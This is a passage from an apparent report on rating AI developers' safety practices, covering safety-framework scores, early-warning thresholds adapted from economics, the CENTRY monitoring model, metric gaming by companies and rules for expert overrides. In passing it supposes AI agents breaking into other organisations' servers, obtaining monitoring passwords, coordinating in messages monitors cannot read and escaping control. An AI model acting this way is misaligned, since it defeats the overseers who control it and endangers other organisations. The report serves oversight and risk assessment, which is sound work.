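Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was 20%. This suggests that most developers could strengthen their governance commitments without waiting for new research.

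These scores are useful for comparing companies' promises and noticing when those promises change, but they are much weaker evidence of what companies do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A framework can also make a company look worse than it is. OpenAI scored only 25% for letting staff speak up because its framework includes no promise to protect them from retaliation, but the Future of Life Institute gave full marks for such protections in OpenAI's separate whistleblowing policy.

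The researchers also assessed whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good, so a company could earn credit for setting a capability threshold that is much too high. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. G42's promises may be sound, but a company that knows the criteria can write a document to match them. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because it applies to the policy before the February rewrite.

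### The AI Safety Index

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including governance, risk assessment and current harms. The evidence comes from public sources and a survey of the companies, and runs to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

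Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The Future of Life Institute had given it 2.64 a year earlier, before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

The loss of the pledge hardly shows in the overall score, partly because that score is an average. Safety frameworks make up one sixth of the total, so a fall of a full letter grade there would lower the overall score by only about 0.17, which small improvements elsewhere could easily hide. The institute has also added indicators since 2025, which makes the two scores harder to compare. An assessor should therefore rely more on the evidence and comments behind the Index than on its overall grades.

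Mistral objects that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers can add the safeguards they need and that outside scrutiny prevents a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone. This is a fair objection to indicators that assume the developer controls how people use the model, but it is much less convincing for governance indicators. A developer can't recall published weights, so the power to stop a release matters even more at a company like Mistral.

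Axios also notes that several panel members are known for their concern about advanced AI. They may grade more strictly than others would, but if they are equally strict with every company, this affects the grades more than the ranking. The uneven evidence is a bigger problem for the ranking, because xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return the survey.

### Whether good ratings predict fewer incidents

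A rating has predictive value only if companies with worse ratings later have more incidents. Neither SaferAI's study nor the latest Index reports a comparison of its ratings with later incidents. SaferAI's study leaves even the link between strong commitments and actual practice to further work.

A rough comparison gives no sign that higher-ranked companies have fewer incidents. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta fifth out of seven companies. The break-ins that Charnock and colleagues list from the following summer involved models from those three. But leading companies have more capable agents, and companies that search harder for incidents find more of them. Three cases are too few to separate these effects from the effect of governance.

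The ratings are also new. The institute published its first Index in November 2024, so its oldest grades have only just reached the two-year mark where the long horizon begins. More frequent ratings wouldn't help much. Rating eight developers every quarter for two years gives 64 ratings, but if the developers' governance barely changes, those provide little more evidence than eight ratings would. The Index also includes past incidents, so a test would have to remove them from the ratings. Otherwise, the Index could appear to predict incidents simply because the same companies keep having them.

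### Why to report reasons instead of a signal

A mechanical signal needs thresholds, and there is too little evidence to say whether a company should worry when fewer than 5% of its researchers work on safety or when fewer than 15% do. The features also depend on one another. A board's power to stop a training run does little if staff are afraid to tell the board what is happening, but a fixed rule could still count that power as a strength.

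At this horizon, the assessor should instead write a short argument covering the path to harm, the evidence and what would change the conclusion. For Anthropic, it might read: "Competition led the company to weaken its restraints in February 2026, and it will probably weaken them further while competition remains this strong. A costly delay for safety reasons would change our view."

An assessor can soften an argument more easily than a number. Asking the same questions in every round makes this harder. The assessor should also attach a probability to a specific event, such as a 20% chance that Anthropic will weaken its current safeguards against biological weapons by the end of 2029. One forecast proves little, but after several years of forecasts across several companies, others could check whether the assessor's reasoning was good.

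## Turning indicators into a mechanical signal

The assessor needs a threshold for each indicator, because no one can judge whether monitoring coverage of 97% is good or bad without deciding where the danger begins. The assessor also needs a rule for combining the results, and should set the thresholds and the rule before seeing the developer's figures. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, with far more crises to learn from.

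### The signals method

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching several economic indicators and treating each one as a warning when it crosses a threshold. A warning means that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, repeated their work at the US Federal Reserve, using data on 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. The method has four steps:

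1. **Define a crisis.** Edison combined falls in a currency with losses of foreign reserves in one index, and counted a crisis when the index rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. This gave 70 crises.
2. **Choose a warning window.** A warning counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months, and as a false alarm if none does.
3. **Try many thresholds.** For each one, count the correct warnings, false alarms, misses and correct silences.
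4. **Keep the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.**

**Noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate**

The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis months in which the indicator gave a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet months in which it did. If an indicator gave warnings at random, the ratio of the two rates would be about 1.

The thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history. An export warning, for instance, might require growth in the lowest tenth of the country's past rates, a cutoff of −0.8% for Korea and −6.5% for Mexico. An assessor could set thresholds for AI developers the same way, since the normal number of near misses differs between companies. But a developer that had always been careless would then get a lenient threshold.

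The noise-to-signal ratio also has a serious weakness, because it favours indicators that are rarely wrong, even if they miss most crises. In Edison's data, the real exchange rate had the best ratio, and a crisis followed 59% of its warnings. When she extended the sample to 28 countries, it still had the best ratio but ranked only 15th by the share of crises it warned of at least once. It gave many correct warnings before some crises and none before others.

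The ratio affects the choice of threshold in the same way. Edison searched for the best cut-off between the most extreme 10% and the most extreme 20% of readings. For most indicators she chose 10%, the strictest cut-off she allowed. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, cite earlier research that found that minimising the ratio leads to many missed crises when crises are rare. Since serious AI incidents are rare and harmful, an assessor shouldn't choose thresholds by minimising the ratio.

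### Deciding how much a miss matters

A better method starts by asking how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used this approach to predict which booms in 18 rich countries would end in a costly slump. They chose the threshold that minimises a loss function:

**L = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate**

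The weight θ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the assessor cares more about misses. In the table below, the indicator is the share of serious security findings that are overdue. The data cover 20 developer-quarters that preceded a stress event and 200 that didn't. Every figure is invented, and bold type marks the lowest loss for each θ.

| Warn when overdue share exceeds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | L if θ = 0.2 | L if θ = 0.5 | L if θ = 0.8 |
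|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 50% | 5% | 0.10 | **0.14** | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 0.19 | 0.16 | **0.18** | 0.19 |
| 10% | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.23 | **0.12** |

As θ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the best threshold falls from 30% to 10%, so the assessor warns earlier and more often. Choosing the threshold by the noise-to-signal ratio would give 40%, which misses four events out of five.

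Alessi and Detken also compare each indicator with ignoring it. If θ is 0.8, an assessor who warned every quarter would have no misses and a loss of 0.20. The 40% threshold has a loss of 0.64, so it is far worse than having no indicator, despite its very low noise-to-signal ratio. The 10% threshold has a loss of 0.12, which is better than having no indicator.

θ expresses a preference, so data can't determine it. Alessi and Detken thought central bankers probably had a θ below 0.5, because the public would blame them for ending a boom over a false alarm, whereas they could soften a slump after it began. For AI developers, θ should usually be well above 0.5, since an unnecessary review does much less harm than a break-in at another company. However, an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid false alarms, as central bankers do. The assessor should therefore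 publish θ before the first round, and ideally someone who doesn't need the developer's cooperation should choose it.

Even with a good θ, the threshold that best fits past data may do worse on new data. Sarlin and von Schweinitz found that optimised thresholds partly fit chance patterns and shift as new observations arrive. An assessor who recalculated them every quarter might move a developer from moderate to high when nothing at the company had changed. Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend setting the threshold from preferences alone. In their simulations and in two crisis models they replicated, this kept thresholds steady and, on average, improved predictions on new data.

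This approach is easiest to apply when a model produces a probability. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the assessor should warn whenever the probability of an event exceeds 20%. At exactly 20%, warnings produce an average of four false alarms for each miss they prevent, so warning and not warning are equally bad.

### When most warnings are false

Suppose a stress event has a 2.6% chance of following in any developer-quarter, which is about 10% a year. The signal catches 80% of events and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet quarters. The chance that an event follows a warning is then:

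**(0.026 × 0.80) ÷ (0.026 × 0.80 + 0.974 × 0.10) = 17.6%**

An event would therefore follow only about 18% of warnings, even though the signal is fairly accurate, because quiet quarters are far more common than quarters before an event.

Even a perfect hit rate would raise the probability that a warning is correct to only 21%, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 52%. With the false-alarm rate still at 10%, a second warning from an equally accurate, independent indicator would raise it to 63%. However, indicators from one developer are rarely independent, because they often come from the same logs and staff.

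Acting on a warning that is probably false can still be right. If an event would cost $100 million and extra monitoring would halve its probability for $2 million, the monitoring is worth buying whenever the chance of an event is above 4%, because halving a 4% chance of losing $100 million saves an expected $2 million. In an ordinary quarter, the chance is 2.6%, so the developer shouldn't buy it. After a warning, the chance is 17.6% and the expected saving is $8.8 million. Without a warning, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

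A pause in training that had the same effect but cost $20 million would need a probability of 40%, so it would take two independent warnings of this kind to justify it.

The 2.6% is a guess. An event would follow about 7% of warnings if the true figure were 1%, and about 30% if it were 5%. Extra monitoring after a warning would be justified in either case. An assessor should do this check before arguing about the exact base rate, which often won't affect the decision.

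The base rate also changes the meaning of θ, because θ weights error rates rather than numbers of errors. With a 2.6% base rate, there are about 37 quiet quarters for every quarter that precedes an event, so setting θ at 0.5 treats one miss as being as bad as about 37 false alarms.

Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed a loss function that includes the base rate. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that small changes in the preference weight could alter its results too much, and that their simpler version was easier to use. Their concern is reasonable for rare events. In Sarlin's function, raising the weight on a miss from 0.95 to 0.99 makes one miss count as much as 99 false alarms instead of 19.

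The assessor can avoid much of this confusion by asking directly how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss. If the answer is 50 and the base rate is 2.6%, θ is about 0.57.

### Thresholds without enough events

Assessing six developers every quarter would produce 24 developer-quarters a year. At a base rate of 2.6%, that means about 0.6 stress events a year, so collecting 20 events would take roughly 32 years. An AI assessor therefore can't set thresholds from a long record of past events, as the International Monetary Fund can with decades of debt crises.

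A handful of events isn't much better than none for setting a threshold. If a signal detected four events out of five, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Thresholds for AI developers therefore have to come mostly from other sources.

**Engineering limits** are the best source of thresholds where they exist. Suppose testers find that an agent needs at least 20 minutes to get from its first suspicious action to another organisation's server. A developer that takes 25 minutes to stop an agent can't reliably prevent a break-in, even if none has happened yet. The threshold might be 10 minutes, to leave room for error. A better model might need only five minutes to reach the server, so testers should repeat their measurements with each major model.

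**Near misses** provide more cases. The assessor could count every incident in which only the last barrier stopped an agent, pool these across developers, and choose thresholds with the loss function. But the resulting signal would predict near misses, which may have different causes from stress events. Companies with better monitoring also record more near misses, so the assessor should first correct the counts for differences in how well each company detects incidents.

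**Expert agreement** is the weakest of these sources, but it is available for every indicator. Each expert should name a threshold privately, before seeing the developer's figures. Suppose seven experts say that monitoring coverage becomes worrying below 90, 95, 95, 98, 99, 99 and 99.9%. The assessor could call coverage below 95% high risk, because at least six of the seven would be worried, and coverage between 95% and 99% moderate risk, because the experts disagree about that range.

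The assessor should publish where each threshold came from, so that readers don't trust a number that seven people guessed as much as one that engineers measured.

### CENTRY, a statistical alternative

Thresholds throw away information, because a reading just past the line counts the same as one far beyond it. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes estimating risk continuously instead. CENTRY is a latent-state model, which uses observable behaviour to infer quantities that nobody can observe directly.

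Its inputs are what an AI system receives, what the system does in response, and any restrictions that CENTRY has already imposed on it. It doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. From these inputs it estimates a fast-changing state of the interaction and three slow-changing risk states, for the system's data, hardware and model. Each estimate has an average and a measure of uncertainty. CENTRY updates them in a cycle:

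1. **Predict.** The model assigns probabilities to what the system might do next.
2. **Measure surprise.** Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so unlikely behaviour scores high.
3. **Explain.** The model revises its estimates of the hidden states, turns each risk state into a rating from 0 to 1, and imposes a restriction if a rating is above its limit.
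4. **Learn.** The model adjusts its own parameters, along with its policy for choosing restrictions.

When the model learns, it tries to maximise this quantity:

**fit to the new interaction − β × distance between the new estimate and the expected one**

The first term rewards estimates that explain what just happened. The second penalises large changes to them, and a higher β makes CENTRY slower to change its estimates after a single odd event.

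Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant confidently replies that no special monitoring is needed and cites no source. The surprise is −ln(0.04), or 3.22, which is above the alarm level of 2.5. CENTRY then puts the data rating at 0.98, above the limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model ratings stay below 0.04. It then requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant answers confidently, and predicts that the data rating will fall to 0.02.

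Banerjee and Raju assumed all these values for the example. They prove many mathematical results and describe how others should evaluate CENTRY, but they report no test on real or simulated data. The 0.98 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, not the probability of harm. The meaning of that variable depends on how well someone has trained the model.

The proofs also depend on strong assumptions. One proof limits how long CENTRY can take to detect a lasting rise in risk, but it assumes that the model already includes the correct size and start time of the change, which in practice are what an assessor most wants to find out.

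CENTRY offers a practical way to set an alarm level without any recorded events. The assessor watches the system during a baseline period of acceptable behaviour and sets the level near the top of the surprise scores from that period. If only 5% of those scores exceed the level, false alarms should occur about 5% of the time while conditions stay the same. But the method doesn't estimate how many dangerous events the alarm would miss. Banerjee and Raju note that harmful behaviour may be unsurprising, and misbehaviour already present during the baseline period would look normal.

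In its present form, CENTRY wouldn't suit the mechanical signal because it keeps changing its own parameters. The same behaviour could get different ratings in March and June, and a developer would find it hard to check why. CENTRY also covers only one AI system at a time and leaves out human oversight, which matters a great deal when assessing a company. If it performs well in tests, an assessor could use it as one more short-horizon indicator.

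### Combining the horizons

Once every indicator has a threshold, the assessor has to combine the indicators. In the table below, the company (Developer C) and all the figures, including the thresholds, are invented.

| Horizon | Indicator | Moderate | High | Developer C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Agent actions that a monitor checked | Below 99% | Below 95% | 97% | Moderate |
| Short | Serious alerts that a person reviewed within 30 minutes | Below 95% | Below 80% | 91% | Moderate |
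| Short | Near misses that only the last barrier stopped, past 6 months | 1 or 2 | 3 or more | 0 | Low |
| Medium | Safety margin | Below 3 months | Below 0 | −1 month | High |
| Medium | Time that past safeguards took, divided by planned time | Above 1.25 | Above 2 | 1.5 | Moderate |
| Medium | Safeguards due this year that passed an outside test | Below 90% | Below 50% | 60% | Moderate |
| Long | Who can stop a training run | Only managers and the board | Only managers | Managers and the board | Moderate |
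| Long | Safety restraints loosened, past 12 months | 1 or 2 | 3 or more | 1 | Moderate |
| Long | Fall in the share of researchers working on safety, past 12 months | Above 10% | Above 25% | 4% | Low |

Within each horizon, Developer C's assessor takes the middle of the three levels, so a single faulty reading can't set the result. If three independent indicators each caught 80% of events and gave false alarms 10% of the time, requiring two of them to agree would catch 90% of events with false alarms only 3% of the time. The benefit is smaller when the indicators share errors.

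The middle level can also hide a serious failure, such as when a company has switched off its monitoring but reviews its few alerts promptly. The assessor should therefore name in advance any indicator that can make a horizon high by itself. A negative safety margin should be one of these, because prompt work on other safeguards doesn't replace a missing one. Under this exception, Developer C's medium horizon is high even though the middle level is moderate. Its short and long horizons are moderate.

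One way to combine the horizons is to average them. If low scores 0, moderate 1 and high 2, Developer C's mean is (1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3, or 1.33, which rounds to 1, a moderate signal. The worst-horizon rule takes the highest of the three levels, so it gives a high signal.

The horizons measure different things, so averaging them doesn't make sense the way it does for several readings of the same thing, whose errors partly cancel. Good monitoring today doesn't make up for a safeguard that will be missing in nine months. Under the averaging rule, one high horizon can never produce a high signal, even if the other two are moderate. A developer with two high horizons and one low one would score 1.33, the same as Developer C, despite being in a clearly worse position.

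The worst-horizon rule seems better for deciding whether to warn, but it gives more false alarms. If each of the three horizons were wrongly high in 10% of quarters, independently of the others, at least one would be wrongly high in 27% of quarters. Reducing that to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 3.5% for each horizon. The assessor therefore has to account for the combination rule when setting thresholds, and can't just choose the best threshold for each indicator separately.

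The rule also gives the same result whether one horizon is high or all three are. Publishing the level for each horizon alongside the result solves this and has no downside. For Developer C, the assessor would write "high (short-term moderate, medium-term high, long-term moderate)", which also shows readers that a break-in next week isn't the main concern.

Long-horizon thresholds are based only on expert agreement, so the written argument about the company's governance should appear beside them. Until better evidence exists, a high long-horizon rating should probably raise the overall signal to moderate at most when the ratings for the other two horizons are low.

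Developer C's result is also fragile. If its safety margin were one month longer, every horizon would be moderate and so would the signal, and the estimates behind the margin could easily be wrong by several months. The assessor should report how close each deciding indicator is to its threshold. Requiring a clear improvement before lowering a level, such as a margin of at least one month, also helps prevent small errors from switching the signal back and forth.

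### How developers can game the signal

Developer C could remove its high signal without making anyone safer. If it assumed slightly slower progress in AI, its forecast would place the dangerous model a month later and the margin would rise to zero. It could also declare a safeguard finished before it works. Any rule that attaches consequences to a number gives the developer a reason to improve that number in the easiest way.

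Regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold partly from its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. Some banks are allowed to calculate this total with their own models, and for years they have made it smaller by choosing favourable assumptions, as Mehta describes.

Mehta expects AI companies to do the same with a proposed measure of how much damage a misaligned model could cause. The measure multiplies the computing power used to train the model by two scores from 0 to 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach. A developer that scored autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the result without changing the model.

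**Standard definitions** make indicators harder to game. Mehta proposes written tables that would lead any trained evaluator to assign the same scores. Mehta also proposes counting the hours that experts have spent trying to break a model, weighted by their access to it. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2, so a developer would gain little from buying thousands of hours of shallow testing. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, so someone would still have to calibrate them.

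**Double reporting** means that the developer publishes its own figure beside the standard one. Suppose Developer C reports 97% coverage using a definition that leaves out activity during training and tests, while the standard definition, which includes that activity, gives 88%. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but readers can see it and ask about it. If the gap widens every quarter, the developer is probably moving activity to places that its own definition doesn't cover.

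**An output floor** limits the benefit of using a favourable method. Under Basel 3.1, the latest international bank rules, a bank can't use its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

An assessor could apply the same idea to Developer C's unmonitored activity, which is 3% by its own definition and 12% by the standard one. The floor would be 72.5% of 12%, or 8.7%, so Developer C's coverage would count as 91.3% and that indicator would move from moderate to high. There is no reason to think that 72.5% is the right figure for AI, but some floor would let developers use better methods while limiting what they gain from worse ones.

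**Unannounced checks** can catch a developer that fixes problems just before each assessment. If a company leaves part of its monitoring switched off on one day in five, an assessor who checks five random days in a quarter has a 67% chance of catching this at least once, and one who checks ten has an 89% chance. The staff who run the monitoring must not be warned, so the access agreement should permit unannounced checks from the start. Mehta would add audit rights and penalties for serious misreporting. Without them, a developer that is caught might lose very little.

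Changing the thresholds often would also make gaming harder, and Mehta favours this because developers find it harder to time releases around moving thresholds. But the signal can then change while the company stays the same, which is the problem Sarlin and von Schweinitz identified. For assessing a single developer, it seems better to keep the thresholds fixed for a year and vary the checks, for example by sampling different teams each quarter or testing a safeguard that isn't in the table.

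None of these remedies stops even an honest developer from concentrating on what the assessor measures and neglecting the rest. The best protection is to compare each improvement with something that should improve alongside it. If Developer C's coverage rises from 97% to 99.5% but its monitors still miss half of the harmless incidents the assessor stages, its coverage has improved much more than its safety.

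## When experts may override the signal

Developer C's signal is high only because its safety margin is one month below zero. Its managers will probably argue that the formula has missed something, and sometimes they will be right. The assessor should therefore decide in advance what would justify overriding the signal.

### The case for judgement and the case against

The best argument for letting experts override the signal is that a fixed rule can't take account of facts it wasn't designed to include. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Similarly, an assessor might learn that one of Developer C's agents has obtained the password to the monitoring system. None of the nine indicators in Developer C's table would change,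 but the danger would be much greater.

New dangers cause the same problem on a larger scale. For example, a new model's agents might begin to coordinate in messages that the monitor can't interpret.

Missing data is a weaker reason for discretion. Experts can estimate a figure that nobody can measure. But if they also estimate figures that the developer refuses to supply, the developer gains by withholding bad news. A fixed rule, such as counting any withheld figure as high risk, works better in that case.

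The arguments against expert judgement are also strong. Two panels can reach different ratings from the same facts, and so can one panel at different times. Assessors who need the developer's cooperation may hesitate to give it a bad rating. People also tend to assume that plans will be carried out, even when their job is to scrutinize the company that made them.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or table, and the formula or table did at least as well in every one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one of the early studies, which resembles the assessor's situation. It used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy.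 The weights came from judgements about earlier research, and some items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions. The scale still predicted about 81% of 343 outcomes correctly, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff.

The largest comparison of predictions by experts and formulas, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they did about equally well. An earlier count by Grove and Meehl found that formulas did better in 64 studies, experts in 8, and neither in 64. It counted one as better only if the gap was roughly the difference between being right 60% and 50% of the time.

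These results are more impressive because in most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did they have less. Experience and training made little difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Grove and Meehl argue against the common suggestion to use both expert judgment and a formula, because no one can follow both when the two disagree. A dental school, for example, can't both admit and reject the same applicant. But they do allow experts' ratings as inputs to a formula. An assessor can therefore ask experts to grade things that are hard to count, such as whether a safeguard withstood an outside test, and let the formula combine the grades.

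This evidence transfers only partly to AI developers. Researchers could check the formulas against many known outcomes, whereas Developer C's thresholds come mostly from engineering tests and expert opinion. Parole boards and hospitals also change more slowly than AI companies, so a formula that worked there last year is more likely to still work this year. Average accuracy is also a poor guide when events are rare.

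Experts who rate AI companies also get little feedback. A doctor sees many patients recover or get worse, but a rater may wait years to find out whether a rating was right. This lack of feedback weakens the case for the formula, but it doesn't make the experts more reliable. The formula is still more consistent and less susceptible to pressure, which seems enough to make it the default.

### How the IMF's staff used judgement

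The International Monetary Fund is a closer comparison because its staff also judge rare crises under pressure. Before the Fund makes an unusually large loan, they must decide whether the borrower's debt is sustainable with high probability, sustainable but not with high probability, or unsustainable. They start from mechanical tests and then apply judgement.

*Exceptional Access Criteria Part II* (Erce 2024), a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, compares the tests, verdicts and outcomes for seven loans approved since 2012. The table shows the five loans for which staff had the same debt-analysis tool at approval. The tool checked how each country's debt and financing needs would respond to shocks such as a recession or a fall in the currency.

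| Loan | Mechanical tests | Staff's verdict on the debt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2014 | Debt flagged under two shocks, financing needs all red | Sustainable with high probability | Default |
| Ukraine, 2015 | All red | Sustainable with high probability | Debt still high in 2018 |
| Argentina, 2018 | Debt flagged under one shock, financing needs under two | Sustainable, but not with high probability | Default |
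| Ecuador, 2020 | Debt flagged under one shock, financing needs all red | Sustainable with high probability | No market access at the end of the programme |
| Egypt, 2020 | All red | Sustainable, but not with high probability | Weak market access at the end of the programme |

In all four cases where the tests of financing needs were entirely red, staff reached a milder verdict than the tests suggested. Not all of these were pure overrides, because Ecuador's test results date from before it restructured its debt, and the 2015 verdict on Ukraine assumed that a restructuring would succeed. Erce concludes that judgement failed to improve on the mechanical signal for Argentina and Ecuador. Of the cases added to an earlier IMF analysis, Egypt's was the only one where judgement brought the verdict closer to the outcome. The earlier analysis had found that staff judgement made the signal worse in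 70% of the cases where it was used.

Argentina's case shows that the direction of an override can change. When the IMF approved the loan in 2018, a second tool gave a green result and staff lowered the verdict to the middle level, which was a good decision because Argentina later defaulted. At the first review, some runs of the tool were red in all three parts. After many more runs, the result returned to the middle level, and some people suspected that staff had worked backwards from the answer they wanted. The official verdict stayed at the middle level until the programme went off track during the fifth review.

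By then the IMF had a large loan to defend. An AI assessor could face similar pressure after telling the public for a year that a company was reasonably safe. Some of the people Erce interviewed thought that career concerns, the IMF's strategic interests and politics had influenced staff judgement. The paper also cites research finding that, in debt assessments for poor countries, governments politically aligned with the IMF's main shareholders were more likely to get an improved rating, especially when the mechanical result was unclear.

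These findings suggest that experts shouldn't have free discretion, but they don't justify banning overrides. An IMF study of low-income countries found that judgement constrained by well-chosen mechanical rules tended to do better than strict rules alone. The tools also had faults. One couldn't represent the growth-linked warrants that Greece and Ukraine had issued, so staff had to calculate the payments another way. The sample is also small, and the IMF now uses a different framework, which may work better.

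### Three ways to ask experts

If experts override a signal, the assessor should at least prevent the most senior person in the room from deciding the answer. Three methods help with this.

**The Delphi method** uses repeated anonymous surveys:

1. Each expert answers the same questions privately and gives reasons.
2. An organiser shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
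3. The experts revise their answers if they wish.
4. The organiser repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing, and then reports the results.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds or disagree with a famous colleague. But they may also move towards the majority just because it is the majority.

**The IDEA protocol** is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

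1. Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them, with a facilitator who makes sure that they mean the same thing by the question.
3. Each expert privately makes a new estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the new estimates, usually by averaging them.

The experts don't have to agree. The process suits an override panel because five people can finish it in a day or two, and the discussion often reveals that two experts read the question differently.

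**Cooke's method**, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how much they know:

1. Experts answer the real questions along with some test questions. The organiser knows, or will soon know, the answers to the test questions, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
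3. The organiser calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
4. The organiser also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a set minimum.

Suppose three experts each answer 20 test questions. Each expert's ranges should miss about two of the true values. In the table below, the misses are split evenly between true values above the range and true values below it, the information scores are invented, and the minimum calibration is 0.05.

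| Expert | True values outside the range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 55% |
| 3 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Expert 3 gives the most precise answers but is wrong far too often. Suppose the real question is whether staff would need more than 30 minutes to stop an escaping agent, and the experts put the probability at 10%, 20% and 2%. A simple average gives about 11%, while Cooke's weights give about 16%.

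For AI developers, test questions could include how many staged incidents a monitor will catch next month, or how a new model will score on a test. But someone who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into break-ins. An assessor could start with the IDEA protocol and add Cooke's weights after collecting perhaps 20 relevant test questions.

### What 272 experts think about AI risks

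Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent Delphi study on AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists professors, policymakers, corporate risk managers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants.

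The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that current practices continued, and again assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

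| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 under current practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive pressure | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with pragmatic efforts, all 24 stayed above 5%.

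Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe, so it would be a mistake to treat them as measured frequencies. They also point out that the participants were specialists in AI risk without proven records as forecasters. The researchers invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. Those who took part may worry more than those who didn't. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters.

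The confidence intervals can mislead too. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval estimates how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. If all such experts share a mistake, surveying more of them would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

The panel disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. They agreed more about who should act, and rated governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for nearly every risk. But agreement on responsibility partly reflects shared values, so it is poor evidence about what will happen.

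The study can help an assessor decide which dangers deserve attention. It couldn't justify an override for Developer C, because it contains no information about that company.

### A rule for overrides

An override rule should let in facts like the professor's broken leg while excluding hunches and pressure. This one has six parts:

1. **The signal stands by default.** If the panel can't agree or runs out of time, the rating is whatever the fixed rule produced.
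2. **The panel writes down a reason.** It must name a fact that the indicators leave out or measure wrongly. Trust in the managers isn't enough.
3. **The panel has evidence.** Someone who doesn't benefit from the change must have checked it.
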